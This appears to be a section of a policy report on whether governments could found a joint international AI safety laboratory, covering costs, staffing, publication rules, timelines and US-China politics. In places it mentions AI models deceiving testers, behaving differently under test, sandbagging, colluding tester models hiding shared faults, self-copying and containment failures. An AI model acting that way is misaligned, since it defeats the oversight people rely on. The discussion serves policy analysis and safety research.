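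AISI had money, experienced staff and years of good relations with the companies, and its government is one of America's closest allies. It still lost its access after a request by one foreign government, apparently made without any new law. Britain quickly regained access through diplomacy, but it has no right to keep it. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some testing evidently continued, since in December Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported another British result.

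This dependence gives other governments a reason to build their own models. Narayan used the same October speech to argue that Britain should develop more technology itself. Clubic presents EUROPA as a response to the same dependence, after American restrictions temporarily cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year. American control over access may therefore encourage some of the competition that a joint laboratory would be meant to reduce.

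## Feasibility of a joint safety laboratory

Proposals for a CERN for AI differ so much in form and purpose that governments can't easily tell which are worth pursuing. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and identifies five concepts among the proposals. It suggests using Porter's five forces to estimate each concept's value and find the coordination problems that founders would have to solve. Michael Porter of Harvard published this business tool in 1979 to explain why some industries are more profitable than others.

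The five forces are existing rivals, possible new entrants, substitute products, suppliers and customers. The stronger they are, the less a firm can keep of the value it creates. Fortune (2025) asked analysts to apply the tool to OpenAI and Google. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner thought new entrants posed little threat, because he couldn't see how another company could catch up with those two and Anthropic. Charlie Dai of Forrester thought chip suppliers had strong bargaining power, since only a few companies design the best chips.

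A joint safety laboratory would be in a weaker position than either company:

| Force | Strength against a joint safety laboratory |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Very strong, because only the developer can provide a closed model |
| Rivals | Strong, because companies can offer researchers more money and newer models |
| Customers | Strong, because a few governments would both pay for the results and use them |
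| Substitutes | Moderate, from national institutes, groups like METR and companies' own tests |
| New entrants | Weak, and mostly welcome |

The laboratory would depend on the same few developers for models that it competed with for staff and whose research could substitute for its own, so it would probably have to accept their terms.

The tool fits a public laboratory only loosely, though. Unlike a firm, which suffers if others copy its products, a safety laboratory succeeds if developers copy its methods. A second laboratory that repeated its experiments would make the results more reliable. Governments can also weaken a supplier's position by law, for instance by requiring developers to provide their models.

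### Money and compute

CERN's members contribute about 1.23 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend as much in about 18 hours as CERN's members contribute in a year. Even the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wants for its European laboratory over three years is less than 2% of what the four companies would invest in that time at the 2026 rate.

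A laboratory that only studied safety wouldn't have to match them. Suppose it rented 10,000 advanced chips all year at $2.50 an hour each:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $219 million

With chips like the best of 2023, the laboratory could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the laboratory could train about six models of that size a year. That would be enough to compare training methods but not to build frontier models. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the level above which Forethought's project would require permission, would occupy all the laboratory's chips for about eight years.

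Altering an existing model is much cheaper than training one. If an experiment needed 1% of the computation used in training, the laboratory could do about a dozen a year on a model of that size, provided the developer handed over the parameters. Testing costs even less. At $20 a run, an experiment with 20,000 runs, like the one on whether models behave differently under test, would cost $400,000.

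| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training experiments | 10,000, rented all year | $219 million |
| Tests of finished models | 50 experiments of 20,000 runs | $20 million |
| Researchers and engineers | 300, at $600,000 each including overheads | $180 million |
| Security, buildings and administration | A quarter of the above | $105 million |
| Total | | $524 million |

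The prices are guesses, but even if everything cost twice as much, the total would still be about two-thirds of what CERN's members pay. It would be several times the budget of Britain's AISI, but a small sum for a group of rich countries. Governments would also have to keep paying, because researchers are unlikely to leave good jobs for an institution that might close after the next election.

A much cheaper institution could do part of the laboratory's work. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes one with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of $12 million a year, and no access to companies' models or training data. The scholars would develop concepts for governing AI, much as RAND and its associates developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability over about fifteen years. They might help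 governments decide what to ask of developers, but they couldn't find out whether a particular model deceives its testers.

### Staff and salaries

AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research posts at more than $300,000, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary. The gap is much wider for a few top researchers. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

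An international organisation has one advantage over a national institute, because its employees usually pay no national income tax. The taxable salary that would leave someone equally well off is

equivalent salary = tax-free salary ÷ (1 − tax rate)

A tax-free salary of $300,000 is worth as much as $500,000 to somebody who would otherwise pay 40% in tax. The benefit is less certain for Americans unless the laboratory reimburses them, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they work.

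A laboratory with 300 researchers could afford competitive salaries, though it couldn't offer shares in a fast-growing company. The difficulty is political, because a finance minister would have to explain why scientists at an international body earn several times as much as the officials who supervise them. In the short run, higher pay also mostly moves existing experts between employers, sometimes out of company safety teams, rather than creating new ones.

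AI agents may take over some of this work. They can already write code and run long series of tests, so a laboratory might need fewer engineers in five years than it would today. But it would then be short of the best research agents instead. These belong to the developers whose models the laboratory would examine, and a developer may use a new agent internally for months before selling it. During those months, the developer's own safety team would have better agents than the laboratory.

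Testing a company's model with another model from the same company is also risky. If both had learned to hide the same fault, the tester might not report it. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving the same task to agents from competing developers and checking a random sample of the work themselves. They would still need enough experts to recognise plausible but wrong results, and companies pay most to keep such people.

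### Publishing findings about confidential models

A safety laboratory with CERN's duty to publish could still study confidential models if its charter defined what counted as a result. It could publish its methods, failure rates and conclusions while keeping parameters, training data and design details secret. It could also give developers time to fix dangerous weaknesses before publishing them, as is customary in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

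Developers would have more influence over this laboratory than software makers have over Project Zero, because Project Zero can buy or download much of what it studies. A developer could make access conditional on approving each report. Even without such a condition, the laboratory's managers might quietly drop an embarrassing study for fear of losing access.

Medicine shows how much selective publication can distort the evidence. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the remaining 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and only three were published as disappointing results. Turner's team could find this out because the regulator had a record of every trial,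 including the unpublished ones.

A joint laboratory should therefore register each experiment before it begins and set a binding deadline for publishing the outcome. The public entry could omit the name of an unannounced model. Delegates from the member states would see the full entry and could ask about a missing report. A developer could still refuse the next experiment, but outsiders would notice.

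In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This could give evaluators earlier access to models, and they might see one behave badly months before its release. The value of the offer depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may look at and whether they can publish without permission. A joint laboratory could supply some of the evaluators under identical contracts with every developer, so no company could say a competitor had received easier terms.

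Contracts wouldn't stop governments from blocking this access. AISI briefly lost early access to American models after a White House request, although the companies had been cooperating with it for years. An international laboratory would need the host government of each major developer to promise not to block its work, and a treaty would be much firmer than a minister's assurance.

### Whether a laboratory could open in time

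CERN's convention came into force 57 months after de Broglie's message. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double about eight to 14 times in 57 months. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during three possible founding periods.

| Model for the founding | Months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
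|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's permanent convention | 57 | 19,000 | 280 |
| CERN's provisional council | 26 | 90 | 13 |
| An earlier European Joint Undertaking | 10 | 6 | 3 |

If agents could complete one-hour tasks at the start, after 57 months at the slower rate they could complete tasks that take a person about seven working weeks. At the faster rate, they could complete tasks that take a person nearly ten working years.

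The larger number is unreliable because small errors in the doubling time compound. A change from four months to five would reduce the increase from 19,000 times to about 2,700. Researchers measured the trend mainly on software tasks with clear goals, and progress may be slower in work where success is harder to judge. The trend also depends on companies continuing to find more chips and electricity, although AI could accelerate it by speeding up its own development. It is also doubtful what the measure means for a ten-year task, because people rarely do one alone.

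If a joint laboratory took as long to set up as CERN did, its founders' plans for particular tests would be obsolete by the time it opened. Its charter should therefore give researchers general duties, such as measuring whether models stay within set limits, and let them choose new experiments without seeking new approval from the member states.

CERN's founders also began design work before ratification, through a provisional council that operated under a short agreement and spent less than 3% of the laboratory's expected cost. National AI safety institutes could do something similar by lending staff to a common team with its own budget and director. A team of fifty people with 1,000 chips would cost roughly $50 million a year, on the same assumptions as before. It could begin with open-weight models. The agreement setting up the team could expire after two years unless governments renewed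 it.

The international network of institutes already shares methods and runs joint tests. A provisional laboratory would add a standing team that could pursue one question for longer than a single exercise. However, it might have no immunity from lawsuits or court orders, which would give developers good reason to keep their newest models away from it. Short contracts would also put off some researchers. The provisional laboratory could develop tests and win trust while diplomats negotiated the remaining terms, but it would be a poor permanent substitute for a fully established one.

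### Political consent in 2026

American consent matters most because the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, and most of the leading closed models. The United States supported CERN without joining it, and American scientists have used its machines ever since, which suggests that the founders of an AI laboratory should ask the United States for permission before asking it to join. That permission would mean letting companies share models and letting American researchers take part.

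Many people inside the companies would probably welcome a joint laboratory. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Fortune's July report on the *Pacing the Frontier* letter (2026) explained that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. The signatories also want countries to coordinate in building the necessary tools, some of which don't exist yet. A way to check a rival's slowdown without seeing its secrets would be a suitable project for a joint laboratory.

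Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a more formal commitment when they signed the White House accord in September. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord is some evidence that companies will accept common safety measures when their competitors do, but it gives an international laboratory no inspection rights.

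The American and Chinese governments have cooperated more than their rivalry might suggest. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

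Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His delegation had taken the same position in Delhi in February.

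The planned exchange on testing is the most encouraging part for a safety laboratory. Both governments apparently think they can discuss how to test a dangerous model without helping each other build one. However, they can do so directly, and may see no need to include other countries. A private channel would also prevent scientists elsewhere from checking what the two governments told each other.

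Export controls could obstruct even modest cooperation. Global Times reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected. Chinese scientists in Beijing might now need an exemption to run a joint experiment on American chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks agricultural trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that quick results there could build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

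Canada has suggested starting with allies. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts in September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* describes a more powerful body that would also regulate model releases and collect incident reports. A smaller group should form more quickly, but its findings about Chinese models would carry less weight in China.

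Even friendly governments may want different things from a joint institution. An article in CERN Courier favours creating more organisations like CERN but warns of technological nationalism and of capture by multinational companies. CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a scientific discipline, and they included Nobel laureates with allies among diplomats. AI also has many eminent scientists willing to campaign, but fewer of the important ones are independent of AI companies, and they disagree about whether the danger is real.

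If the United States refused altogether, a laboratory could still study open-weight models and develop tests for others to use. But it would have to wait for access to closed models, where new dangers may appear first.

### Whether enforcement should come first

Some advocates of strict international rules think governments should set aside the idea of a laboratory and start with red lines, meaning things no developer may do, followed by an inspectorate like the IAEA. They believe that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research, so a laboratory without power over developers would not change anyone's incentives. A new public developer would probably trail the leading companies by a generation or more, and merging the companies into one careful project seems politically impossible. But many companies already accepted the principle of limits at the Seoul summit in 2024, when they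 promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable.

These advocates also argue that governments needn't wait for perfect technical standards. The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had settled every threshold, and the Montreal Protocol became stricter as scientists learned more. Both examples support the argument, but the nuclear case, which they also cite, happened in the opposite order. States founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors much of their present work, opened for signature only in 1968.

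In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for a strongly enforced agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, American opposition would probably prevent concrete action. By late November 2026, the closest thing to such an agreement that the two leading AI powers had announced was the understanding about military decisions. The campaigners hadn't said where the lines should be, but an earlier statement signed by many of the same people would ban AI systems from copying themselves without approval, seeking power, carrying out cyberattacks on their own and deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging").

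On 13 October, after the summer's hacking incidents, 463 experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a more specific request in an open letter about models capable of hacking. The letter, quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, recommends that developers at first keep such models "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks. An international body would then set standards for safer ways to give them internet access. Developers would report every containment failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that the group drafted the letter after consulting people in both AI and computer security.

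The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, which supports the case for enforcement. Others dispute the need for a new body. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA.

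The letter also contains part of the answer to those who would postpone research. Inspectors can already check whether a machine has a network connection, but nobody can yet write an equally reliable standard for connecting a capable agent to the internet. The signatories say that better alignment and stronger containment are both necessary. Frazier likewise treats risk research as the first step towards regulation.

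Scientists had identified the missing research two years earlier, when a group that included Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan met in Venice in September 2024. They proposed requiring developers to make a strong case for the safety of their most capable models before release, with independent audits. They also said researchers still needed to develop ways for states to verify such claims, according to IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024). To keep this research independent, they wanted it done around the world with money from many governments and philanthropists. This proposal resembles a joint safety laboratory, but they didn't ask for one, and a grant fund might also meet their conditions.

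Unreliable tests could discredit an inspectorate. Suppose that one model in 20 breaks a rule against sandbagging, and that a test catches 90% of those models but wrongly accuses 10% of the others. The chance that an accused model is guilty is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the accusations would be false, and a developer could easily persuade its government to ignore them. If researchers cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of accusations would be correct, which would make enforcement easier to defend without any change in the law.

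Better tests achieve little if inspectors can't use them. If the tests detect 30% of dangerous models and inspectors can examine only 20% of all models, the inspectors will find 6% of the dangerous ones. Doubling either figure raises the result to 12%. Research and enforcement therefore make each other more valuable, and governments should spend the next dollar on whichever it would improve by the larger proportion. At present a small team could probably improve some tests quickly, while wider inspection would take years of negotiation.

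Nuclear test bans developed in a similar way. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The American government then spent heavily on seismology, which made hidden tests easier to detect. A treaty banning all nuclear tests and providing for a worldwide monitoring network opened for signature in 1996. It still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Research had resolved much of the technical objection to a full ban, but it couldn't make governments give up the option to test.

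An AI inspectorate could begin by checking air gaps and incident reports while a laboratory worked on tests for deception. Winning American support would be harder for the inspectorate than for the laboratory. In November, the American government said it expected to exchange testing methods with China and, within ten days, opposed global rules. Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that governments accept research more easily because it doesn't require them or their companies to stop anything.
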